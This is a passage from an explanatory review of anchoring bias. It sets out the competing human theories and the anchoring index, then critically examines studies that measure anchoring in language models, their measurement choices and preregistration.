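# Testing Which Human Theory of Anchoring, If Any, Fits Language Model Behaviour

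## What anchoring is and how people's anchoring has been explained

When people estimate a quantity they are unsure of, their answers tend to be closer to a number they have just seen than they would have been without it. This tendency is called anchoring. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016) lists cases where psychologists have found it, including estate agents' valuations, judges' sentences, negotiations and supermarket purchases.

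The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. The wheel's number had no bearing on the question, and paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce its influence.

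Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, often shift their numerical answers in a similar way when a number appears earlier in the text they receive. Researchers call this anchoring too. Psychologists have proposed several competing explanations of anchoring, but they devised all of them for people.

*Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) notes that psychologists have used "anchoring" to mean a procedure (showing people an uninformative number), a result (estimates that end up too close to that number) and a mental process that might produce the result. Researchers who report anchoring in a language model have usually run the procedure and found the result, but haven't established which process produced it. Here, an *anchor* is a number that subjects see before they estimate and whose influence the experimenter wants to test. An *anchoring effect*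 is the shift of the estimate toward the anchor, whatever causes it.

### The standard procedure and its variants

Most human studies keep the two steps of the 1974 experiment. Subjects first say whether the quantity is higher or lower than the anchor (the *comparative question*), then give a number for it (the *absolute estimate*). The effect is strong enough that *Anchoring effect*, a guide to classroom demonstrations, recommends only 20 participants, each answering four pairs of questions.

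In the original experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told their subjects to reach an estimate by moving upward or downward from the given number. Because subjects were told to adjust, the experiment is weak evidence that people adjust without being told to. Many later versions leave out this instruction, and modern wordings usually just ask the two questions.

The comparative question makes people notice the anchor and consider it as a possible value of the quantity. A *bare anchor* comes without such a question and without any stated link to the quantity. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) introduce the idea in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* by asking whether someone who has just written down a friend's address, number 3459, would give a higher estimate of how many physicians practise in town than someone whose friend lives at number 63. They predicted that arbitrary numbers can have this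 influence if people pay enough attention to them. In studies of language models, the bare anchor is often a sentence about a slot machine.

An *informative anchor* comes from a source that could know the answer. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which estate agents valued a house after reading a packet that included its listing price. The agents' valuations followed the price, but listing prices often reflect appraised values, so it was reasonable to use them. Many researchers therefore prefer to take anchors from wheels, dice and telephone numbers. Subjects may still assume that the experimenter mentioned a number for a reason, but this is harder to believe when the source is obviously random.

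People can also supply the starting value themselves. In another part of the 1974 paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there, and the first few products are larger in the descending order. In the stricter sense, a *self-generated anchor* is a value that a person recalls unprompted and knows to be close but wrong. For example, most people asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest will think of 100°C and know that the answer is lower.

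Chapman and Johnson warn that similar effects from different procedures may not share a mechanism. This also applies to language models, so an experiment that uses a sentence about a slot machine and one that uses a comparative question may be measuring different things.

### The anchoring index

A raw difference between two groups says little unless one knows how far apart the anchors were. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a method that takes account of this. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without any anchor. The experimenter then sets the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, so that both are values some people would have given anyway. For the length of the Mississippi, the two anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. The *anchoring index* is a ratio:

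anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 when the anchors make no difference to the typical estimate, and 1 when the typical estimates lie as far apart as the anchors do. The 1974 result gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent human figures from a survey of 2,058 people in the United States. One question asked some participants whether there are more or fewer than 65 African countries in the United Nations, and asked others the same about 12. Both groups then estimated the number. The mean estimates were 48.22 after the high anchor and 26.36 after the low one, so the index is 21.86 ÷ 53, or about 0.41. A second question asked about the height of the tallest redwood tree, with anchors of 1,000 and 85 feet. The mean estimates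 were 839.18 and 165.00 feet, so the index is 674.18 ÷ 915, or about 0.74. The same people answered the same questions again a few weeks later, with the same anchors.

| Question | Anchors | Means, first survey | Index | Means, repeat | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African countries in the UN | 65 and 12 | 48.22 and 26.36 | 0.41 | 50.82 and 32.02 | 0.35 |
| Tallest redwood, in feet | 1,000 and 85 | 839.18 and 165.00 | 0.74 | 824.01 and 213.17 | 0.67 |

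The original index uses medians, whereas Toubia and colleagues report means, and the two can differ a good deal when a few people guess wildly. One participant in Harris and Speekenbrink's study, for example, put the weight of a giraffe at a million pounds. The UN question shows signs of this problem. In the first survey the difference was 21.86, with a t statistic of 4.57. In the repeat the difference was smaller, 18.80, but the t statistic was 13.57. Since t is the difference divided by its standard error, the standard error must have been about three and a half times as large in the first survey, even though the same people answered both. A handful of very large guesses would make a mean that much less precise but would barely affect a median. The 0.41 is therefore best read as approximate.

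The index also cannot show which of the two anchors had the larger effect, because it does not include a group that saw no anchor. On the UN question, the high-anchor group came fairly close to the correct answer of 54 and the low-anchor group fell far short, but this does not establish that the anchor of 12 had the larger effect. A one-anchor version of the index solves this by measuring from an unanchored control group. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* gives the formula as the anchored group's median minus the control group's median, divided by the distance from the control median to the anchor.

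Studies of models have added further versions of the index. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) takes logarithms of the estimates and anchors before forming the ratio, with anchors set at the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. Logarithms suit quantities that range over several orders of magnitude because they treat a doubling the same way at any size. Applied to the human means from the first survey, the logarithmic formula gives about 0.36 for the UN question and 0.66 for the redwood question, compared with 0.41 and 0.74 without logarithms. A model's index can be meaningfully compared with a human one only if both come from the same formula and similar anchors.

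### Four explanations that predict the same effect

In Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation, the *adjustment account*, people take the anchor as a starting value, move away from it in the direction that seems right, and stop too early. In one version, they stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who starts at 1,000 feet will then settle near the top of the range of plausible redwood heights, and someone who starts at 85 feet will settle near the bottom.

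In the *selective accessibility account*, anchoring comes from what people remember. To decide whether the tallest redwood is taller than 1,000 feet, a person considers whether it might be about that tall. This brings to mind knowledge that fits that height, such as gigantic trunks or photographs of people dwarfed by the roots. A comparison with 85 feet brings to mind more ordinary trees. The person then bases their absolute estimate on the most accessible knowledge, and their impression of the tree has really changed.

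According to the *scale distortion account*, an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their impression of the target. Harris and Speekenbrink give the example of estimating a giraffe's weight. After someone has considered 5 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems heavier. A smaller number now matches their unchanged impression of the giraffe's weight, so their estimate drops.

*Numeric priming* is the simplest candidate explanation. Seeing a number makes that number, or others near it, more likely to come up as an answer, whatever it originally referred to. This doesn't require any change in what the person knows about redwoods or in what a foot means to them.

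Chapman and Johnson distinguish three stages at which an anchor could act: when people retrieve information about the target, when they combine it into a judgement, and when they express the judgement on a scale. Selective accessibility belongs to the retrieval stage and scale distortion to the expression stage. Adjustment fits most naturally in the combining stage, as a way of reaching a judgement from a starting value. Wilson and colleagues place priming earlier still, when a number first comes to mind as a possible answer.

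The basic experiment cannot distinguish between the four accounts. If one group sees an anchor of 1,000 feet and another sees 85 feet, every account predicts higher estimates in the first group. None predicts the size of the gap precisely enough for an index of 0.74, or of 0.41, to count against it. So when a language model gives a higher answer after a high anchor than after a low one, the result is equally compatible with all four accounts and with a process that has no human counterpart.

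The accounts predict different results only when the experimenter changes something besides the size of the anchor, such as the incentive to keep adjusting, the comparative question, the unit of the answer or the relation between the anchor and the target. Such experiments have not settled which account is right, even for people. Harris and Speekenbrink note that several processes may produce anchoring effects, either together or each in its own situations. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) write in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* that no theory is generally accepted, and that contradictory findings and failed replications have not helped. Researchers therefore have no single agreed human mechanism to compare a language model with.

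### What is different when the subject is a language model

A language model receives a text, the *prompt*, and continues it one *token* at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a piece of a number. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software can always take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*.

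A model's probabilities let experimenters detect shifts too small to change its most probable answer, which they cannot do with a person. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to an answer of 20, 0.3 to 30 and 0.2 to 50. The average answer, weighted by probability, is 29. If an anchor moves 0.1 of probability from 20 to 50, the average rises to 32, but the most probable answer is still 20. An experimenter who looks only at the most probable answer will miss this effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measures anchoring over the whole distribution, using the anchors 10 and 65 from the original experiment.

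The same anchor could also work differently in different kinds of model. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training to follow instructions, and a *reasoning model* has learned to write out its reasoning, in units called *reasoning tokens*, before it answers. A base model may continue a question with whatever usually follows such a question on the web, while an instruction-tuned model is more likely to treat it as a request for an accurate answer.

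Perhaps the most important difference is that a person who has seen the number 65 must remember it, and may half forget it while thinking about Africa. In the usual set-up, the anchor stays in the model's prompt throughout, so the model can use it directly when computing every token of its answer. Simple copying is therefore a more serious possibility for a model than for a person. An experimenter can also give the same model the high and the low anchor in separate runs, with nothing carried over from one to the other, whereas human studies usually need two groups of people to do this.

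Many of the questions come from human research. Röseler and colleagues built the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, or OpAQ, by pooling data from 96 studies, which contain 88,914 estimates by 21,359 participants on 412 items. They recorded whether each study asked a comparative question, and whether its anchor was openly random, unexplained, relevant to the target or self-generated. Of the items, 355 have a true value. OpAQ is therefore a convenient source of questions with known human responses. For example, in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 of its questions into multiple choice and put a sentence about a slot machine in front.

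When researchers reuse well-known items from human studies, a model may already know the answers. Toubia and colleagues had a language model play the part of each of their survey participants, and 98.8% of these simulated people gave the correct figure of 54 African countries. The anchors had no effect on that question, although they did on the redwood question. An unanchored control run can reveal such cases before anyone mistakes them for resistance to anchoring. Researchers can also write new questions. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) does this in SynAnchors, a set of 60 items with a comparative question and 40 with a bare number, all checked to confirm that the tested models did not already know the answers. Unlike OpAQ, such a set has no large body of human estimates to compare the models with.

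## Whether language models show an anchoring effect

A theory of anchoring in language models has to explain how often an anchor shifts a model's answers, by how much, and in which models. Published studies disagree on all three. Some find large effects, some find none, and in one the answers moved slightly away from the anchor. The studies also differ in what they count as anchoring and in how likely the models were to know the answers already, which could explain much of the disagreement.

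### The SynAnchors results

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues tested 11 models on the 100 SynAnchors items. In the 60 comparative items, the model first answers a comparative question with only "higher" or "lower", then gives an absolute estimate in the same conversation. One item asks how much water the world's avocado growers use in a year. The true figure is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers after each anchor, or 30 for Qwen3 because of cost. They counted an item as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly (p < 0.05 in a t-test) and the anchoring index was above 0.4.

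The other 40 items use bare anchors. A sentence such as "The number of socks in your drawer: 939" comes before a question about how many trees the Amazon rainforest has. Each model answered 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. The *relative error* is the average absolute difference between paired answers, as a fraction of the answer without the sentence. An item counted as anchored if the difference was significant and the relative error was above 0.2.

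In the table, smaller models come first and the last two are reasoning models.

| Model | Comparative items used | Index | Anchored, comparative | Relative error | Anchored, bare | Anchored, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44 | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 29 | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% | 46.3% |
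| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54 | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 26 | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60 | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% | 22.0% |
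| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The share of anchored items ranges from 22.0% for Qwen3 to 60.5% for the smallest model. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is common, that larger models show less of it, and that reasoning models show the least. They note that bare anchors have less influence than comparative questions. GPT-4o, for example, was anchored on 36.7% of the comparative items and 12.8% of the bare ones.

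The column of items used matters for the first of these comparisons because Huang and colleagues left out any item with fewer than 30 usable answers in either group, and small models often failed to give one. They published percentages without item counts, but only one set of counts fits the percentages for comparative, bare and combined items. Only two of the 60 comparative items remained for the smallest model, so its 60.5% comes almost entirely from bare anchors. Phi-3.5-mini and Falcon3 lost more than half of theirs. The small models' figures therefore cover a different set of questions.

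Among the six models that kept all 60 comparative items, the decline is modest. The number of anchored items was 29 for GPT-4o-mini, 26 for Qwen2.5-7B, 23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 22 for GPT-4o, 20 for Qwen3 and 19 for DeepSeek-R1. If the 60 items are a sample of possible questions, each model's share of anchored items has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the four-item difference between Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence that the models differ. The decline is clearer for bare anchors, from 35% for Qwen2.5-7B to 5% for Qwen3.

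The two reasoning models also differ from the rest in size, maker and training data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Huang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to draft the candidate questions, which people then filtered. A cleaner test would vary the amount of reasoning within a single model.

### How the measures affect the count

The original anchoring index is negative when estimates move away from the anchors. Huang and colleagues take its absolute value because, on a few questions, some models gave lower answers after the high anchor than after the low one. Suppose a model's median answer to the avocado question were 5 billion cubic metres after the high anchor and 8.6 billion after the low one. The index would be (5 − 8.6) ÷ (10.85 − 3.65), or −0.5. With the absolute value of 0.5, the question would count as anchored even though the answers moved away from the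 anchors.

Because the index is unsigned, it loses information that is important for testing theories of anchoring. All four human accounts predict a shift toward the anchor in the standard procedure, so a shift away from it is evidence against them, but the index adds that shift to the total. Huang and colleagues do not report how many anchored items were reversed. Judging from their remark about "a few questions", there were probably not many, but a signed index would have shown whether that is right.

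The relative error has no direction either, and it rises with randomness in a model's answers. A model that answers 70, 100 or 130 with equal probability, whatever sentence comes first, would have a relative error of about 0.29, above the threshold of 0.2, because its paired answers would often differ by chance. A model with erratic answers will therefore score higher than a consistent one even if neither responds to the anchor. Small models may be more erratic, which would explain part of the fall in relative error from about 0.6 to about 0.1 down the table.

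The significance test is meant to screen out such cases, but Huang and colleagues removed the highest and lowest 15% of answers. If they then ran an ordinary t-test on the rest, as their description suggests, the test would underestimate the random variation. For normally distributed answers, the false-positive rate would be about 20% instead of 5%. The comparative items are somewhat better protected against false positives than the bare items, because a chance difference must also produce an index above 0.4. On the bare items, randomness alone can push the relative error over its threshold.

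A significant difference on a bare item might also come from the extra sentence itself rather than the number in it, because the control condition has no such sentence. One SynAnchors item mentions 514 phone notifications and then asks how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (the answer is 15). If the typical answer fell from 15 to 10, the item could count as anchored, even though 514 should have pulled the answer upward. Comparing the same sentence with a high and a low number would avoid this problem.

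The criteria are strict in other ways. A model that reliably shifts its answers by 30% of the distance between the anchors fails the 0.4 cut-off. The human participants in the repeat survey by Toubia and colleagues would also fail, with an index of 0.35 on the United Nations question.

Huang and colleagues compare their figures with a human range of 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most of the models are anchored at least as strongly as people. Six of the 11 models reach 0.4, but the comparison is too loose to rank models against people. The models' figures are absolute values capped at 1.0, and their anchors lie between half and twice the true value, whereas Jacowitz and Kahneman took their anchors from the spread of people's unanchored guesses.

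Even with these reservations, there is an effect to explain. About a third of the comparative items produced a large and significant difference even in the strongest models, and reversals were apparently rare. The exact percentages and the ranking of models with similar scores are much less certain.

### Mixed results in other studies

Lou and Sun tested GPT models with a different kind of anchor, which Huang and colleagues describe as hints containing facts and expert opinions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* summarises the study as finding that the stronger GPT models were still anchored when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the hint. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models are anchored less, but the two studies may have measured different things. An expert's opinion is informative, so a capable model might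 have good reason to give it weight.

Studies of other practical settings are also poor evidence that a model follows an irrelevant number, though their results matter to anyone who uses such systems. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate prices, with the seller instructed to use anchoring, and concluded that models are influenced by anchoring "like humans". *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) argues that when a model grades a text, seeing an earlier score compromises the independence of the new one. An asking price and an earlier grade are not irrelevant, because both carry some information about the right answer.

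Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) report the clearest negative result, and one of the oldest, in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-3, which is long out of date. To avoid answers the model could have memorised, they asked it for the length of random strings of 40 to 60 punctuation marks. The prompts looked like computer code, and the anchor was a number assigned to a variable on an earlier line, either between 10 and 29 or between 71 and 90. In two further versions, the prompt displayed another string with its correct length, and that length was the anchor. Each version used 840 prompts.

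| Version | Mean estimate, small anchor | Mean estimate, large anchor | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 41.50 | 41.28 | 0.61 |
| Two numbers | 41.08 | 39.90 | 0.006 |
| One example string | 45.78 | 42.04 | < 0.001 |
| Two example strings | 48.86 | 46.31 | < 0.001 |

The first version shows no effect. In the other three, the estimates were slightly lower after large anchors, the reverse of an anchoring effect. The average small and large anchors were about 61 apart, so the largest reversal corresponds to an index of about −0.06. If the index used an absolute value, this reversal would have appeared as a weak anchoring effect.

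Shaki and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 showed no anchoring, but their results support only the narrower claim that bare anchors in code-like prompts did not pull its estimates of string length upward. They asked no comparative question, so they did not test the procedure that produces the standard human effect. They also recorded only the most probable answer to each prompt, which could hide a small effect but would not explain the reversals.

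*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), by Malberg and colleagues, is one of two broader benchmarks and tests 20 models for 30 biases. In its anchoring test, the model gives an estimate either directly or after comparing the quantity with a given number, and any difference between the two estimates counts as the effect. The model answers on an 11-point percentage scale. If the options are 10 percentage points apart, rounding may hide a shift of two or three percentage points. The test also changes two things at once, because the anchored prompt adds both a number and an extra task.

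*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reports that AnchorBench, which Borjigin and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and presents them through several prompt "pathways". Results separated this way are better for testing theories than a single overall rate, because the human accounts make different predictions about irrelevant numbers.

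Recent publications often test old models. *Bias by Necessity* (May 2026) describes its 12 models as frontier systems, but they include GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, which were all about two years old or older by then. An anchoring rate from such a study may be weak evidence about current models, especially if newer models can correctly answer more of the questions.

### Known answers and memorised experiments

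An anchor has little scope to change a model's estimate when the model can recall the answer, as with the number of African countries in the United Nations. Shaki and colleagues rejected such classic questions because GPT-3 could simply answer them. They also describe other researchers' attempt to repeat 14 psychology experiments with GPT-3. In six of these, its answers hardly varied between conditions because it so strongly favoured one answer.

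In an anchoring study, this certainty produces a false null that is easy to mistake for resistance to anchors. The pricing experiment in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, which ran 20 trials per condition on each of five models, may contain examples. The index was about 0.13 for GPT-4o and about 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Each of the other three models gave the same answer every time, with either anchor. These identical answers cannot show whether the models were immune to anchoring in general or the scenario suggested one obvious price to them.

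Researchers often screen out questions a model already knows by checking whether it answers them correctly without an anchor. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) suggests that this is not enough. It tested base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama and Qwen models (a distilled model is trained on another model's outputs) and found that anchoring was weaker where a model was more confident, whether or not its answer was right. A question that a model answers wrongly but confidently would pass the screen, and the model could still show no anchoring on it. Screening should therefore also check how widely the unanchored answers vary.

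Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors had more influence than low ones, an asymmetry that the two-anchor index would miss.

Because anchoring depends on the model's confidence, Qwen3's overall rate of 22% applies only to that model on those 100 questions. Harder questions would probably raise the rate and easier ones would lower it, even if the model handled anchors in the same way. Question sets also go out of date as newer models learn the answers. Huang and colleagues checked that their models did not know the SynAnchors answers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* took 30 of its 50 main anchoring items from that set in late 2026, but dropped its planned tests on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because the models knew too many answers in a pilot.

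Memorising an experiment can cause the opposite error. The 1974 wheel-of-fortune result appears in many textbooks and articles, usually with its anchors and median estimates. A model that has learned those passages could answer 45 after seeing 65, and 25 after seeing 10, because the numbers occur together in its training text. The experimenter would then record an effect exactly as large as the human one, even though the model has no process that anchors its estimates in general.

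Shaki and colleagues considered a similar objection to the other effects they found in GPT-3. They thought the model had probably seen papers about those effects, but that those papers were unlikely to contain text in the format of their prompts. This argument is reasonable for unusual prompts but much weaker for studies that keep the original questions and anchors. *Bias by Necessity*, for instance, adapted 20 items from Jacowitz and Kahneman and placed the anchors at roughly the original percentiles.

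Memorisation could also hide an effect. Articles about anchoring explain that the wheel is irrelevant, and a model that recognises the set-up might answer accordingly. So the result on a classic item isn't enough to tell whether memorisation has produced an effect or hidden one. A simple check is to keep the question but replace the published anchors of 10 and 65 with, say, 17 and 58. If the model has only memorised the result, the effect should weaken or the answers should stay near 25 and 45. A second check is to use new questions of similar difficulty.

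### Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications

Researchers must also choose the model, the wording of the prompt, the distance of the anchors and the treatment of strange answers. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much these choices can matter by running an anchoring experiment in every combination of a set of reasonable options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
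| Model | 9, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | human-like persona, incentive, none |
| Anchor distance | high, medium, low |
| Delivery of the anchor | comparative, embedded, incidental |
| Estimation question | 5 different questions |
| Outliers | include, exclude |

Multiplying the options gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ranged from clearly negative, through zero, to above 1.0. Vaccaro puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or reversed anchoring, depending on which defensible specification they picked.

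A researcher who tests several models can still report a misleading result by choosing which models to include after seeing the results. Nine models can form 84 different groups of three, so if a paper reports human-like anchoring in three models, those three may be the ones that happened to agree, even if they come from different families.

The range is not evidence that anchoring in models is an illusion. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether the effect is real. Each extreme comes from a single pairing of model and question, where chance and odd answers have the most influence. Vaccaro also does not report how many of the 2,430 indices fall within the human range, so human-like results could be common or rare. Individual human results vary too. The redwood question in the survey by Toubia and colleagues gave an index of 0.74, outside the range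 that Vaccaro treats as typical.

Some of the variation is also what we would expect if anchoring were real. Comparative questions and incidental numbers affect people differently, and the SynAnchors results show a similar difference in models. Prompt wording also affects the results, even when the model and questions stay the same. When Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to rethink its answers, the share of anchored comparative items rose from 43.3% to 55.0%. When they instead asked it to set out its own criteria first, the share fell to 34.5%.

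The 2,430 specifications undermine the general claim that "models anchor like humans". That claim is true of some models under some prompts and false of others, and a study that reports a single specification cannot show which case is typical. Even an index inside the human range would only show that the shift was similar in size. A more defensible claim would specify the model, the procedure and the questions, and include the spread of results across them.

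### Preregistering an anchoring study

Vaccaro proposes preregistration as a remedy, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Psychologists adopted the practice after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro argues that studies of AI systems need it more, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and nobody sees the runs that the researcher leaves out.

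Under the proposed template, researchers specify the exact version of each model, the sampling settings, and the limits on output length and retries. If they use a model through a company's servers, they should also record the date, since the company may change the model without changing its name. They must give every prompt word for word, including any system prompt, and state in advance how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers. They also name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and separate confirmatory tests from exploratory ones.

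Two requirements address selective reporting. Researchers must disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. If they plan to check the result across several prompts or models, they must list them all beforehand and report every one. An anchoring study that followed these rules could not omit the models that showed no effect.

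The template also allows researchers to make decisions in stages if they set the rules beforehand. One of Vaccaro's examples is to replace questions with harder ones from a backup set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. An anchoring study could similarly commit to replacing any question on which the model's unanchored answers barely vary. This would help exclude questions whose answers the model already knows, without selecting questions by the size of the anchoring effect.

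Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro cites, doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who distrusts the result can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published version shows only that this version works, and doesn't reveal the versions that were discarded. The template makes it riskier for a dishonest researcher to explore first and register afterwards, but cannot prevent it. Vaccaro also concedes that any single registered specification is arbitrary, and suggests registering a set of specifications and a rule for combining their results.

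A study that tests the human theories of anchoring should report results separately for comparative, embedded and incidental anchors, and should register a prediction about how they will differ. Under the selective accessibility account, the comparison itself should matter, whereas numeric priming needs only the number. Averaging over the three kinds of anchor would hide this difference, though it may be reasonable for someone who wants one overall figure.

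## Treating the anchor as information

The four human accounts explain how a number could shift an estimate even if it carried no information about the quantity. A rival explanation is that the subject takes the number as a hint. Someone who doesn't know how tall redwoods grow, and who reads a question that mentions 1,000 feet, might reasonably suspect that the true height is close to that. On this *information reading*, a shift toward the anchor is an ordinary use of evidence. Whether a justified shift can still count as a bias is a separate question.

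### How far a hint should move an estimate

Suppose a person's belief about a quantity follows a bell curve, and the person then gets a hint from a source that makes random errors. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate as a weighted average of the two:

new estimate = belief + w × (hint − belief)

w = belief variance ÷ (belief variance + hint variance)

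The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is large when a value is uncertain. In *precision weighting*, each value counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance.

Suppose a person's belief is 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the hint is 160 with a standard deviation of 40. The variances are 400 and 1,600, so w is 400 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2. The estimate moves a fifth of the way from 100 to 160 and ends at 112. If the belief has a standard deviation of only 10, w falls to 100 ÷ 1,700, or about 0.06, and the estimate ends at about 103.5. The formula does not include the true value, so a confident person should resist the hint just as much when wrong as when right.

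The weight w is also the anchoring index, because if the high and low anchors come from equally reliable sources, the two estimates will differ by w times the distance between the anchors. The 1974 index of 0.36 would mean that people treated a wheel of fortune as a source whose typical error was only about a third larger than their own. A person who believed that the wheel was random should have given it no weight.

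The information reading also has a weakness, because any index between 0 and 1 fits the formula if the theorist is free to choose how reliable the subject thought the hint was. The reading is testable only when the experimenter measures the subject's uncertainty and controls what the subject knows about the source.

Psychologists have used weighted averages to describe anchoring in people. In *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, Choplin and Tawney proposed adapting Anderson's integration model, an older model of how judgements move toward other values. They note that the modeller must know or estimate what each person would have answered without the anchor.

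Turner and Schley (2016), in *The anchor integration model*, argued that existing theories of anchoring made only qualitative predictions, and developed a model that measures the size of the effect. The model treats the anchor as one of several inputs that people combine with what they already believe. Harris and Speekenbrink cite it as a direct application of theories of information aggregation, in which the combined judgement lies closer to the less uncertain input. Turner and Schley built one version for comparing groups and another for differences between individuals, and fitted each to data from two experiments. They call the model descriptive. A good fit shows how much weight people gave the anchor, but not whether they believed it was informative.

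Choplin and Tawney's difficulty is much smaller with a language model, because an experimenter can ask the same question without the anchor in a separate run. The spread of the unanchored answers also measures the model's uncertainty, but only roughly, because training can make a model's answers less varied without making the model better informed.

### Why a number in a question can look like a hint

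In ordinary conversation, people expect what others tell them to be relevant, a principle that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. Langeborg and Eriksson (2016), in *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, explain that this is why experimenters usually tell participants the anchor is random.

Harris and Speekenbrink took this precaution in an experiment where participants started and stopped a random number generator themselves. The participants said whether a giraffe weighed more or less than that number of pounds, then estimated its height. A low number reduced the mean estimate from 17.05 feet to 15.30, which is hard to explain if people use the anchor as a hint. But a high number did not raise the estimate, and the two anchored groups did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the view that people treat the anchor as information.

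Training encourages language models to treat a number as a hint. In the text they learn from, a number that comes just before a question often bears on the answer, as in a school arithmetic problem or a company report. Instruction tuning then rewards models for using the material that users supply, since most tasks require it. The habit of using numbers in the prompt should affect answers most when the model has no other information.

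Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found a contrast of this kind in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The median anchoring index was 0.000 for real quantities that the model knew and between 0.90 and 1.01 for quantities involving invented commodities. This pattern did not change when the prompt named anchoring as the subject of the study.

The formula gives both results. When a model is certain of a fact, its belief variance is near zero, so w is near 0. When it has no information about a quantity, the variance is very large, so w is near 1. Bose notes that the pattern is equally consistent with rational use of the only available signal. The pattern would also appear if the model copied the anchor whenever it had no answer of its own, or if it adjusted from the anchor and stopped at once because no value seemed implausible.

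Bose used a human index of about 0.49 for comparison, and the model's medians are either far above or far below it. The questions covered quantities that the model knew either very well or hardly at all, so quantities it half knows might still produce intermediate values.

### Random numbers and reliable sources

People who use an anchor as a hint should give it more weight when it comes from a source that could know the answer. Langeborg and Eriksson tested this with 144 students in Sweden. One group learned that the anchors were random. Another learned that they were answers from an expert who had been close to the truth in similar tests. A third group learned nothing about where the anchors came from. All three groups saw the same anchors, 70% and 130% of the true value, and answered a comparative question before each estimate.

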